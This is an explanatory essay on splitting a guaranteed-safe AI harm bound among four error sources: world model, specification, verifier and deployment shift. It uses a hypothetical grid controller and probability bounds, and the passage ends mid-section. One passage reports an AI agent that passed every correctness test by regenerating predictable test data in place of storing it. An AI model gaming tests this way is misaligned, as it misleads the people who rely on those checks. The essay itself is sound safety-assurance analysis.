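# Dividing a guaranteed-safe AI error budget among world model, specification, verifier and deployment shift

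## What the harm bound says and the four errors outside it

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers deploy a system only once they have a proved upper limit on the probability that it does harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and the definition. The idea comes from older branches of engineering, where the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must meet strict safety standards before their products are used. The paper compares this with the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

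A harm bound is an upper limit on the real-world probability of a defined harm over a stated period. Testing alone rarely supports a small bound. Suppose the bound is one chance in 10,000 per year that the controller of an electricity grid causes a death. To support that figure at 95% confidence from experience alone, an operator would need to run the grid under unchanged conditions for roughly 30,000 years without such a death. Guaranteed-safe AI replaces most of this experience with a mathematical model of the grid and a proof about the model. This makes small bounds achievable, but the proof covers only what happens inside the model. The real probability of harm also depends on whether the model is accurate, whether the formal definition of safety covers every harm, whether the proof is correct, and whether the grid stays the same. An error budget divides the harm bound among these four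 sources of error.

### The formal definition

The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions change its surroundings. A safety specification sets out, in the vocabulary of the world model, which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI system against the specification inside the model and produces a certificate that other people can audit. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues turn this into four mathematical objects:

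- a policy π, which takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action;
- a world model m, which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation;
- a specification ψ, which takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1;
- a verifier V_ψ, which takes a policy and a world model and returns a set of values as its answer for that number.

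A guaranteed-safe AI system is the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V_ψ⟩, where the verifier's output must lie in a permissible set. For a grid controller, ψ could be the probability of violating the safety limits, and the permissible set could contain every value below a small threshold. The world model returns a set of distributions rather than a single one because modellers often cannot assign a probability to, for example, a person's choice. They can still list the possibilities and require the specification to hold for each.

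Nothing in the tuple represents the actual grid. The verifier certifies the in-model risk p, which is a property of π and m. If a quite different grid replaced the actual one, the tuple would still meet the definition and p would not change.

The informal version of the definition ties the world model to reality by requiring it to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them. (A sound over-approximation allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more.) The formal version omits this requirement. It also doesn't require the verifier to be sound, only to compute or estimate the value of ψ. So a system can satisfy the formal definition with a poor model and a faulty verifier.

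Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the world model may be wrong, but reply that modellers can build their uncertainty into it. They add that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is a good argument against relying on tests instead, but it is less useful for calculating a harm bound for the real grid, because an explicit assumption can still be false and the bound has to include the chance that it is.

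### ARIA's specification formula

The best-known attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Its founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, contains an example of what a specification could look like:

E_{ω∼Ω} ( ∃v:V  Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10^-4

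Each ω is one way everything unknown could turn out, including the weather, equipment failures and demand, and is drawn from the probability distribution Ω. WorldModel has a slot S for the controller. The formula compares two runs of the model on the same ω, one with the AI controller in the slot and one with a controller that does nothing. The part in brackets is true if some individual v is harmed in the AI run but not in the do-nothing run. Counting true as 1 and false as 0, the expectation E is the probability that the bracket is true, and the specification requires this probability to be below one in 10,000.

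The formula limits the harm an AI system causes and does not account for its net benefit. A storm that cuts off a village under either controller adds nothing to the total, since the same people come to harm in both runs. A controller that saves a thousand people and kills one who would have lived does add to it. One death counts as much as ten thousand, because the quantifier requires only that some v exist. The formula also specifies no time period, and 10^-4 per hour is a much weaker bound than 10^-4 per year.

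If the do-nothing baseline for a grid means that nobody dispatches any power, the grid collapses in the baseline run. Nearly everyone who could suffer from a blackout already suffers from one there, so the AI controller could black out the country without violating the specification. The definition of harm in an appendix to Dalrymple and colleagues' paper avoids this by comparing the outcome with a default level of utility that depends on the context. For a grid, the sensible default is the service that human control rooms provide today.

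Both runs in the formula are runs of WorldModel. The real grid is as absent here as it is from the formal definition.

ARIA's programme has since changed course. In late 2025 Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected, so funding a dedicated team to train specialised ones had lost much of its value. Nora Ammann describes the resulting changes in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, which replaced Dalrymple's thesis in May 2026. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first application. The programme had hoped for an international consensus that powerful AI should run only behind verified "gatekeepers", but now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes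 fleets of AI agents that model and verify critical systems. The new thesis keeps the upper bound on harm relative to a do-nothing counterfactual. Ammann adds that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which also take up most of an error budget.

### A controller for one year

Grid balancing is a good running example, and it was on ARIA's list of possible demonstrations from the start. ARIA also funds SAGEflex, which the University of Oxford (2025) described as a framework for coordinating a net-zero British grid with millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) reports that the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal lasted about ten hours and killed at least eight people.

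In this simplified example, an AI controller decides once an hour how much power each plant and battery supplies, making 8,760 decisions in a year. Real grids also need corrections within seconds, which the example leaves to existing automatic equipment. Harm means at least one death from a loss of supply that present control-room practice would have prevented. The total harm bound is 10^-4 for the year. The threshold comes from ARIA's formula, and the one-year period comes from Dalrymple's comparison with nuclear plants, whose systems must often be shown to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. Spread evenly, the bound is about 1.1 × 10^-8 per hourly decision.

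The formal specification sets a minimum voltage, a minimum number of minutes of backup power, and a limit of four hours on how long any district can go without power. The first two are the kind of rule Dalrymple gives as examples. None of the rules mentions death. The certificate holds only under stated operating conditions, including at most 20 gigawatts (GW) of rooftop solar panels. All the engineering figures in the example, including the four hours and the 20 GW, are invented.

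### The four errors

Four things can make the real risk exceed the certified p:

- World-model error: the true dynamics, under the operating conditions declared at certification, are not among those the world model allows.
- Specification gap: some outcome that people would count as the harm satisfies the formal specification.
- Verifier unsoundness: the verifier accepts a claim that is false in the world model.
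- Deployment shift: during use, conditions leave the range declared at certification.

The closest published match comes from software engineering. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish a requirement gap (between the written requirements and what people want), a model gap (between the modelled environment and the real one) and an evaluation gap (the check passes a program that breaks the requirements inside the model). They also describe programs that were acceptable when checked but failed later, such as one that runs out of memory after a driver update. In their view, a sound proof can close the evaluation gap, provided that the proof software is correct, but nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap or the model gap is closed in a changing world. They count ageing assumptions as part of the model gap. It is better for an error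 budget to count later change separately, because operators can watch for it during use, while the other errors are already present at certification.

The definitions look easy to tell apart until one applies them to the grid.

In the first example, growth in rooftop solar can be either deployment shift or a world-model error, depending on the wording of the certificate. Households keep installing panels after certification, and in September total capacity passes the certificate's declared ceiling of 20 GW. This is deployment shift, because conditions have left the declared range. If the certificate had declared no ceiling and the modellers had fixed capacity at its level at the time, the same growth would be a world-model error, because the declared conditions would permit it but the model would not. The example is realistic, since Dalrymple lists keeping network models up to date with new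 rooftop solar among the energy applications for the programme.

A wrong demand model raises a similar question of timing. Suppose the model assumes that evening demand never departs from the forecast by more than 3 GW, but departures of 4 GW have occurred on cold evenings for years. That is a world-model error from the first day. If departures reach 4 GW only because a new tariff leads drivers to charge their cars at the same hour, the classification again depends on whether the declared conditions covered tariffs. A demand model that allows departures of 6 GW when the true maximum is 4 GW is also inaccurate, but this doesn't count as an error because the model is still a sound over-approximation.

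A specification gap occurs when the specification holds but a harm that nobody listed happens. For example, the controller cuts off power to a district for three hours to protect the rest of the grid, and a man who depends on a ventilator at home dies. The specification held because the outage stayed within the four-hour limit. The world model made no error either, even though it contains no ventilators. It need only be right about the quantities it contains, and every voltage and outage went as it allows. If leaving something out were enough for a world-model error, every specification gap would also be a world-model error.

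Rounding errors can occur in the verifier or in the computer that runs the controller. If the verifier rounds the wrong way and certifies a p of 2 × 10^-5 when the true value inside the model is 3 × 10^-5, the claim is false in the world model and the verifier is unsound. Repeating the calculation with exact arithmetic would expose the mistake without any data from the grid. If the controller's computer does the rounding, the verifier's claim about the mathematical function π can be true while the computer produces something slightly different. That belongs with world-model error, since "the deployed program computes π" is an assumption about the world. The assumption shouldn't be taken for granted, since Dalrymple made compiling a neural network into a program that faithfully implements the verified function a stretch goal.

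### One incident, one error

Real incidents often fit more than one definition. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database, and achieved a sixfold gain while passing every correctness test. The test data were predictable, so the agent regenerated the values on demand instead of storing them. The requirements did not state that the store must keep what clients put into it, which is a requirement gap. The test data were also unlike real data, which is a model gap. Fixing either gap would not have fixed the other.

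The grid can do worse. Suppose that rooftop solar passes 20 GW in September. In October a bank of cloud cuts solar output faster than the world model allows at any level of capacity, the controller disconnects a district for three hours, and the man on the ventilator dies. Deployment shift, world-model error and specification gap all apply. Engineers who want to prevent the next death should repair all three. A budget, though, needs one entry per incident, or it pays for the same death three times. Four questions in a fixed order settle the matter:

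1. Had conditions left the declared range at any point before the harm? If so, the incident is deployment shift.
2. If not, do the true dynamics fall outside what the world model allows? If so, it is world-model error.
3. If not, did the outcome satisfy the formal specification? If so, it is a specification gap.
4. If not, was the verifier's claim false in the world model? If so, it is verifier unsoundness.

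An incident that passes all four questions violated the specification on a grid that behaved as modelled, and the probability of that violation was correctly certified. It belongs to the in-model risk p, and nobody made a mistake. Every possible harm therefore falls under exactly one of five headings, so the five risks can be added up.

The October death counts as deployment shift. So would a death on a December night, even though the panels produce nothing then and cannot have mattered. The certificate holds only under the declared conditions, so once they have lapsed it gives no guarantee against any harm, whatever the cause. Asking whether the shift caused the harm would require a judgement that experts could dispute after every incident. Without that test, deployment shift needs a somewhat larger share of the budget than its causal role alone would justify.

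The order determines which category an incident belongs to, but investigators could not always identify it. If the world model gives a 4 GW departure a probability of one in a billion and such a departure happens, the model may be wrong, or the year may have been extraordinarily unlucky, since the model did not strictly rule it out. A single evening is poor evidence for deciding which.

An error can also be present and do no damage. Krentsel and colleagues point out that some wrongly accepted programs never meet the condition that would break them. The four-hour rule has its gap from the day someone writes it, but the gap kills someone only if a cut of that length reaches a person who cannot survive it.

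### Frequency and degree of belief

The budget uses probability in two senses. One is frequency, where 10^-4 means that the harm occurs in about one in 10,000 years, counted over a very large number of years on grids like this one. Dalrymple and colleagues use this sense when they propose that society limit how often per year adverse events of a given size may occur. Probability can also be a degree of belief, in which case 10^-4 is how strongly a well-informed person should expect the harm this year, given the evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues use this second sense in a footnote, writing that if there is reason to think the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step over n steps, and a policy provably meets the specification in the model, then "we should believe" that it does so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

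The frequency reading works well for the in-model risk, because storms and generator failures recur and a modeller can count them. It doesn't work for the verifier. If a rounding error makes the verifier's claim about this controller false, the claim is false in all 10,000 imagined years, so a share of 10^-5 for verifier unsoundness cannot mean that the verifier is wrong one year in 100,000. It can mean either that someone is 99.999% confident in this certificate or that about one in 100,000 certificates from comparable verifiers is false. The second meaning is also a frequency, but over certificates instead of years, and someone has to decide which verifiers are comparable.

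World-model error resembles verifier unsoundness here because a wrong demand model stays wrong all year. The other two shares are mixed. Whether the specification allows the ventilator death is fixed when someone writes it, but whether the death occurs depends partly on chance. Deployment shift happens during the year, and past years offer some record of it, but the next change to the grid may be of a kind not seen in any past year.

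The total is therefore a degree of belief. Frequencies can go into it, because someone who knows only that a damaging storm arrives one year in fifty should assign a 2% probability to one arriving this year. But confidence in a proof checker can't be converted back into a count of blackouts. Two experts can accept the same proof about the same controller and still reach different harm bounds, even if neither makes an arithmetic error.

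## Adding the errors with the union bound

Since every possible death falls under exactly one of the five headings, the probability of harm is the sum of five probabilities. Nobody can calculate most of them directly, because they concern combinations of events, such as "the demand model was wrong, solar capacity stayed below its ceiling, and somebody died". The union bound replaces each combination with a simpler event that is at least as probable. It is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If it rains on 30% of days and a gale blows on 10%, at most 40% of days have rain or a gale, and fewer if some days have both. The events need not be independent. For the harm bound, the rule gives:

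P(harm) ≤ p + P(world-model error) + P(specification gap) + P(verifier unsoundness) + P(deployment shift)

The sum has five terms, one for each of the four errors and one for the in-model risk p, which also uses part of the budget. ARIA's example specification limits a probability inside the world model to 10^-4. A grid controller that only just met that specification would use up the whole harm bound, leaving nothing for the chance that the model is wrong.

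### The derivation

Let H be the event that harm occurs during the year, and V the event that the controller violates the specification while conditions are still inside the declared range. The four errors become events too. World-model error (W) and verifier unsoundness (U) keep their earlier definitions. The other two are now tied to the moment of harm:

- D, deployment shift: conditions leave the declared range before any harm has occurred.
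- G, specification gap: harm occurs although the specification has held up to that moment.

The inequality then takes five lines:

1. P(H) ≤ P(D) + P(H and not D)
2. P(H and not D) ≤ P(W) + P(H and not D and not W)
3. P(H and not D and not W) ≤ P(G) + P(V and not W)
4. P(V and not W) ≤ P(U) + P(V and not W and not U)
5. P(V and not W and not U) ≤ p

Substituting each line into the one above it gives the result.

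Line 1 splits the harmful years into those with D and those without. It then counts every year with D against the budget, including years in which solar capacity passes 20 GW and nobody dies. Lines 2 and 4 do the same for W and U. Line 3 covers years in which somebody died and conditions had not left the range beforehand. If the specification held until the death, the year is in G. Otherwise, the controller violated the specification before the death, while conditions were inside the range, and the year is in V.

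Only line 5 uses the proof. If the verifier's claim is true, p is an upper bound on the probability of V under all dynamics the world model allows. If there is also no world-model error, the real grid's dynamics are among them, so the bound applies to the real grid.

G is defined more narrowly than W and U, covering only the years in which the gap in the grid's specification kills someone. The specification certainly has a gap, since it permits a three-hour power cut that can kill a man on a ventilator. If G meant "the specification has a gap", P(G) would be 1 and the inequality would be true but useless. Narrowing W in the same way, to "the model is wrong and somebody dies", would give a smaller total. But it would require estimating how often an unknown modelling mistake is fatal, and anyone who knew enough to do that could probably correct the mistake.

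### Harm before exit

Line 5 works because W and U are settled before the first hour of the year, so assuming the model and the certificate are correct doesn't select years with mild weather. Deployment shift, however, happens during the year and may be connected with the events that cause harm.

If p is the probability of a violation given that conditions stay in range all year, p + P(D) can be far below the true risk. Suppose every violation kills someone, and after any fatal blackout the regulator puts the grid under emergency rules, which the certificate doesn't cover. Every year with a violation then also contains an exit from the declared conditions, so p is zero however dangerous the controller is. If violations occur in one year in 100, and conditions leave the range before any harm in one year in 50,000, p + P(D) is 2 × 10^-5, while the true risk is at least 10^-2. The sum misses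 violations that happen before the exit, because p excludes every year with an exit and P(D) counts only exits that come before any harm.

So p must bound the probability that a violation comes before any exit. In practice, the modelled run stops at the hour conditions leave the declared range, and the verifier counts violations up to that hour. The sum would also be valid if every exit counted against the budget, whether it came before or after a violation. But then the controller's own failures would appear under deployment shift, where no proof limits them.

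The controller can cause some exits itself, for example by pushing the grid's frequency into a region where the power plant models no longer hold. For world models based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification should also require the system to stay where the theories are accurate. Under such a rule, an exit that the controller causes is a violation, so the verifier can include it in p. The controller can't stop households from buying solar panels, so that kind of exit remains in the last term.

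Conditioning also affects an early decomposition from machine learning. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) considered a self-driving system made of sub-modules, such as one that prevents collisions with vehicles and another that protects pedestrians. They proved that the system's failure probability is at most twice the sum of the sub-modules' failure probabilities, plus the probability that the system fails although every sub-module worked. The factor of two arises because the proof takes the sub-modules in order and uses the probability that each fails given that the earlier ones worked. They assume that the sub-modules all work together at least half the time, and conditioning on an event that probable can at most double a probability. Lines 1 to 5 avoid this factor by using joint events ("H and not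 D") instead of conditional ones. In the grid example with equal shares, doubling the four error terms would raise the total from 10^-4 to 1.8 × 10^-4.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expected to bound the sub-module terms with data and prior assumptions. They assumed that the last term, which covers accidents such as a tyre exploding, was close to zero. In guaranteed-safe AI, the earlier terms are harder to bound than the last. They correspond to the four errors, for which data are scarce, while the last term corresponds to p, which a verifier can prove.

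### Adams's theorem

The same inequality exists in logic. The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how uncertain the conclusion of a valid argument can be when its premises are uncertain, where a statement's uncertainty is one minus its probability. Adams's theorem is that the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes first established the result in 1966.

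Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, proves the bound with a matchbox. Two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 units long, must fit lengthwise into a box one unit long. Their lengths add up to 1.7 units, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. The lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises, and the overlap for the probability that both are true. The probability that at least one premise is false is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of their separate uncertainties, 0.1 and 0.2. A conclusion that follows from both premises is at least as probable as the two together, so its uncertainty is also at most 0.3. The argument extends to more premises by adding them one at a time.

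The grid guarantee is an argument of this kind. Its conclusion is that no harm occurs this year, and its premises are:

1. Conditions do not leave the declared range before harm occurs.
2. The world model allows the true dynamics.
3. No harm occurs while the specification holds.
4. The verifier's claim is true in the world model.
5. If the world model allows the true dynamics and the verifier's claim is true, the controller does not violate the specification before conditions leave the range.

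The uncertainty of each of the first four premises is the probability of the corresponding error, and the uncertainty of the fifth is at most p. The fifth premise must be conditional, because without the "if" it would be a claim about the real grid that no verifier has proved.

The number of premises matters because their uncertainties add up. In the lottery paradox, each of a million tickets will almost certainly lose, yet the conclusion that none of them will win is false. In 1975 Adams and Levine observed that people who reason from two, three or four premises are unlikely to reach a highly improbable conclusion, although the summed uncertainty may still be unacceptably high. The argument here has only five premises, but one of them, "the world model allows the true dynamics", combines everything the modellers assumed about lines, plants and consumers. If it stands for 1,000 separate assumptions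 and its share of the error budget is 2 × 10^-5, the average doubt about each assumption can be at most 2 × 10^-8.

Engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) know the theorem as the "sum of doubts". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied it to a seven-component fragment of a case about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. To have 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. A share of 2 × 10^-5 in the grid budget corresponds to 99.998% confidence.

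The sum of doubts does not require the claims to be independent, as the derivation above shows, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, list it as requiring no assumptions about dependency. They once promoted the method but no longer recommend it for general use, because the calculated confidence falls with every level of a large argument and hardly reflects the argument's structure. That objection is fair when several claims support the same conclusion in different ways, since a doubt about one need not damage the conclusion. It has less force here because the grid argument depends on all five of its premises. The sum can still be well above the true risk.

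### Probabilities, distances and confidence parameters

Experts who try to fill in the five terms will produce different kinds of quantities, some of which cannot be added directly to the sum.

The probability that an assumption is false can be added as a term in the union bound. If we are 99.998% confident that the verifier's claim is true, that term is 2 × 10^-5. Some assumptions can be checked during operation. For this purpose, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, built monitors that estimate the probability that each assumption behind a system's verified guarantee holds. They then combined these estimates into a confidence in the guarantee. In two case studies, the combined estimates were better calibrated than those of the individual monitors.

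A modeller may instead accept that the model is wrong and state how far it is from reality. One measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the real distribution over year-long histories of the grid is within distance d of one that the world model allows, then the real probability of a violation before exit is at most p + d, because such a violation is an event in those histories. The sum then uses d in place of P(W), the probability that the model is wrong. Even if the model is certainly wrong, d limits how much its error can raise the probability of a violation.

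Most other distances need converting first. Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into another, so for electricity demand it is in gigawatts. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that a small Wasserstein distance doesn't guarantee a small change in risk. Suppose evening demand in the model peaks just below the level at which a power line trips. If real demand is 0.01 GW higher every evening, the distance is tiny but the line trips. The 0.01 can't be added to p, because it is an amount of power and not a probability. The paper's guarantee therefore also requires a certificate of sensitivity, which limits how quickly risk can change as conditions move. Multiplying the distance by this limit gives a probability that can be added to the sum.

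A confidence parameter, δ, is the probability that a statistical bound fails because the data were unrepresentative. It often appears together with distances between distributions. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) bounds the remaining risk of a robot or vehicle by replacing, in turn, the true policy with a modelled one, the true distribution of scenarios with a modelled one, and an exact average with a finite sample of simulations. Each replacement adds an error to the estimated risk. The first two errors are differences between distributions, counted only where they affect failures. The third is a sampling error, and any limit on it holds only with a stated confidence.

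### From ε and δ to one number

A typical statistical result is that the probability of failure is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. That is two numbers, and the budget needs one. Let R be the true but unknown probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, R is no more than ε. Otherwise R could be anything up to 1, so:

P(failure) ≤ (1 − δ) × ε + δ × 1 = ε + δ − εδ ≤ ε + δ

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) derived this formula in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* to examine a habit they had seen in real safety assessments. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that its protection software failed on fewer than one demand in 10,000. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in a failure probability of 10^-4 made it safe to treat 10^-3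 as the true value. Under the formula, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the 10^-4 claim.

Since ε and δ play the same role in the formula, the larger one mostly determines the result, and that is usually δ. In another example from Bishop and colleagues, a system that survives 4,602 representative test demands without failure has a failure probability below 10^-3 with 99% confidence. Combined, these give a bound of about 0.011, of which 0.010 comes from the missing 1% of confidence. At the usual 95% confidence, δ alone is 500 times the grid's total harm bound, however small ε is.

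Developers of AI agents now face the same problem. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), a security engineer tests a tool, such as one that removes personal data from text, and uses the upper end of a confidence interval as its failure rate. If a bound on overall harm relies on many such intervals, the union bound must also include the chance that each interval is wrong. For twenty tools tested at 95% confidence, those chances add up to 1.

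The conversion also depends on what δ means. For a standard confidence interval, δ is the share of test campaigns in which the method would set the limit too low, but the formula requires the probability that the limit from this particular campaign is too low. Treating the two as equal is a judgement about the evidence. Bishop and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from an expert's own confidence in the claim.

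Doubt about a single rate should be counted only once. If ε limits the probability of failure in each hour, and δ is the experts' doubt about that limit, the probability of failure over the year is at most 8,760ε + δ. Converting each hour separately and then adding would give 8,760 × (ε + δ), which is more than 8% when δ = 10^-5, even though the experts have the same doubt in every hour. Bishop and colleagues likewise warn that a bound derived for one demand can't simply be reused for many, and that the worst case has to be recalculated for the whole period.

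The formula is conservative because it treats the doubt as certain failure. Operating experience without failures can lower the bound. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005, which converts to 0.0105. After only 50 demands without failure, the figure falls to 0.00057, since a system that always failed would have failed on the first. If each year of the grid's operation counts as one demand, their formula implies that ten years without a death would reduce δ's contribution to the bound to about δ/29. This reduction is useful, but it requires ten years under unchanged conditions, and no amount of experience can take this bound below ε.

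### Frequencies and beliefs in the same sum

In ε + δ, ε is usually a frequency and δ a degree of belief. The sum is a degree of belief, like the overall harm bound, but you can't tell from it how much comes from each term.

Two controllers can both have a total of 2 × 10^-5 for different reasons. Experts know that controller A causes a death about once in 50,000 years. They think controller B almost certainly never causes one, but there is a 1-in-50,000 chance that it has a flaw that kills somebody every year. The two are equally risky for one grid over one year, but not when thirty countries install the same controller. With A, the chance of at least one death somewhere in the first year is then about 6 × 10^-4, if the countries' accidents are independent. With B it is still 2 × 10^-5, but if the flaw exists, people die in all thirty countries. One year without a death is enough to rule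 out B's flaw, but even a century without one would provide little evidence about A's death rate.

A regulator responsible for thirty grids could reasonably prefer A or B, and the total alone gives no basis for choosing between them. Engineers call the uncertainty about A aleatory (due to chance) and the uncertainty about B epistemic (due to limited knowledge). *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Bloomfield and Rushby, includes a pattern for safety cases with a separate argument for each. A harm budget should similarly state, beside the total, how much of it is aleatory and how much is epistemic.

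### Five equal shares

The simplest way to divide a budget is equally. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for estimating and monitoring AI risk over time, does this with its total failure probability δ, giving δ/(3T) to each of three risk components at each of T steps. The paper recommends equal division when there is no principled reason to favour one component, and adds that it need not be efficient. For the grid, five equal shares of the 10^-4 harm bound are 2 × 10^-5 each:

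| Term | What a share of 2 × 10^-5 requires |
|---|---|
| In-model risk | The controller violates the specification before conditions leave the range in at most one year in 50,000, an average of 2.3 × 10^-9 per hourly decision |
| World-model error | 99.998% confidence that the model allows the true dynamics |
| Specification gap | A death occurs while the specification holds in at most one year in 50,000 |
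| Verifier unsoundness | 99.998% confidence that the certified claim is true in the model |
| Deployment shift | Conditions leave the declared range before any harm with a probability of at most one in 50,000 for the year |

A verifier that certifies p = 2 × 10^-5 uses exactly its share. If better software or a better controller reduced p to zero, the total would fall only to 8 × 10^-5, because four-fifths of the budget is allocated to errors outside the proof.

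The total is much more sensitive to an increase in one term. If the modellers are 99% confident in the world model, which would be a strong endorsement in most fields, that term is 0.01 and the total is about 0.0101, about a hundred times the harm bound. A 1% chance that rooftop solar passes 20 GW before any harm has the same effect. Dividing the budget unequally could allow more for the largest terms, but even the whole 10^-4 is only a hundredth of either 1% term.

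## How far the sum overstates or understates the risk

The sum of the five terms is an upper limit, and the true risk may be well below it because the sum counts a year with two errors twice and counts a year in which an error does no damage as if somebody had died. For the grid, these harmless errors matter much more than the double counting that critics of the union bound usually have in mind.

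### The Fréchet limits

If we know only the probability of each of the five events, the probability that at least one occurs lies between the largest of these probabilities and their sum, capped at 1. *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026) traces these limits to George Boole in 1854 and credits Maurice Fréchet with proving that they are the best possible. The table compares three cases, each with the grid's equal shares and with much larger probabilities.

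| How the five events are related | Each 2 × 10^-5 | Each 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever occur in the same year | 10^-4 | 0.75 |
| Independent | 9.9996 × 10^-5 | 0.556 |
| Always together | 2 × 10^-5 | 0.15 |

The top row is the sum. When the probabilities are small, the sum is 0.004% above the exact value for independent events, because two such events coincide with a probability of 4 × 10^-10. When each probability is 0.15, events often coincide and the sum is 35% too high.

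The gap is largest when the events always occur together, a factor of five in both columns. Five is the maximum for any five events, because the sum of their probabilities is at most five times the largest one. The gap shrinks when one term is much larger than the others. If the world-model term is 0.01 and the other four are 2 × 10^-5 each, the sum is 0.01008 and the lower limit is 0.01, so knowing exactly how the errors are related would lower the total by less than 1%.

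Assuming independence therefore has little benefit, and the assumption would be hard to defend when the errors can share a cause or when a controller is optimised against the weakest part of the guarantee. The sum is still valid when errors share a cause, but the errors coincide more often, which moves the true value down towards the lower limit.

### Errors that do no harm

The lower limit applies to the probability that an error or violation occurs. The probability of harm can be lower still, because a wrong model or a faulty proof may never hurt anyone. With the letters from the derivation of the union bound (H for harm, V for a violation, and W, G, U and D for the four errors), a tighter inequality is:

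P(H) ≤ p × P(H | V) + P(W) × P(H | W) + P(G) + P(U) × P(H | U) + P(D) × P(H | D)

P(H | W) is the probability that somebody dies during the year if the world model is wrong, and the other conditional probabilities work the same way. For V, the model and the certificate are assumed to be correct. P(G) has no second factor because a specification gap already includes a death. Setting every second factor to 1 gives the original sum.

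Suppose the modellers are 99% confident in the world model, and that a controller with a wrong model would cause a death in only one year in 500. The world-model term then falls from 0.01 to 2 × 10^-5, which equals its share of the error budget. This is a 500-fold reduction, whereas accounting for overlaps can reduce the sum of five terms by at most a factor of five. However, the one-in-500 figure is hard to justify.

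The second factor is easiest to justify for violations inside the model. Voltage dips and short power cuts happen regularly, so how often they kill people can be estimated from records. But the factor is also least needed for these violations, because a better controller or a tighter proof can reduce p directly.

The evidence is much weaker for world-model error. Suppose engineers have found 30 mistakes in earlier demand models, none of which led to a death. If those mistakes are representative, they support an upper limit of about 10% on P(H | W) at 95% confidence, far above one in 500. But they may not be representative, because people ran the grid at the time, and an optimising controller is more likely than they were to push it into states where the model is too permissive.

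A verifier's mistake can be almost harmless or remove the guarantee altogether. The earlier rounding error understated p by only 10^-5, so nearly every year is still safe. If a bug makes the verifier accept any claim, the certificate is no evidence that the controller is safe. A small P(H | U) is justified only if there is reason to think that such bugs are rare among the bugs that remain.

A separate safeguard can provide a better argument, because it may work whatever the error is. Suppose control of the grid returns to the human control room whenever conditions leave the declared range. The example counts only deaths that present control-room practice would have prevented, so a successful handover leaves almost no harm to count. P(H | D) is then roughly the probability that the handover fails or comes too late. If conditions leave the range with 1% probability and one handover in 500 fails,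 the product is again 2 × 10^-5.

That calculation requires the failure rate of handovers *when conditions have left the range*. A rate from routine drills is not enough, because the storm that pushes the grid out of range may also cut the control room's communications. If 1 in 500 is only the overall probability that a handover would fail this year, and nothing is known about how such failures relate to conditions leaving the range, the probability of both happening could be as high as 0.002, a hundred times the share. Shared causes make it less cautious to multiply the probability of an error by that of a failed safeguard, even though they make the sum of several error probabilities more cautious.

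The same problem affects any argument that harm requires several things to go wrong. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) derives the best possible limits on the probability that at least k of n events occur, given only their separate probabilities. For five events that each have probability 2 × 10^-5, the probability that at least two occur can be as high as 5 × 10^-5, compared with about 4 × 10^-9 if they were independent. So without evidence about how the events are related, knowing that no single event could kill anyone would only halve the bound on harm, from 10^-4 to 5 × 10^-5.

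### Subtracting overlaps

Engineers who know that two errors often coincide can subtract some of the double counting. The standard method is Hunter's bound, which *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019) attributes to papers by Hunter in 1976 and Worsley in 1982. Draw each event as a point, and join the points with links so that they are all connected but no links form a loop. This is a spanning tree, and for five events it has four links. The bound is the sum of the probabilities minus the overlaps along the links:

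P(at least one event) ≤ Σ P(A_i) − Σ_{links} P(A_i and A_j)

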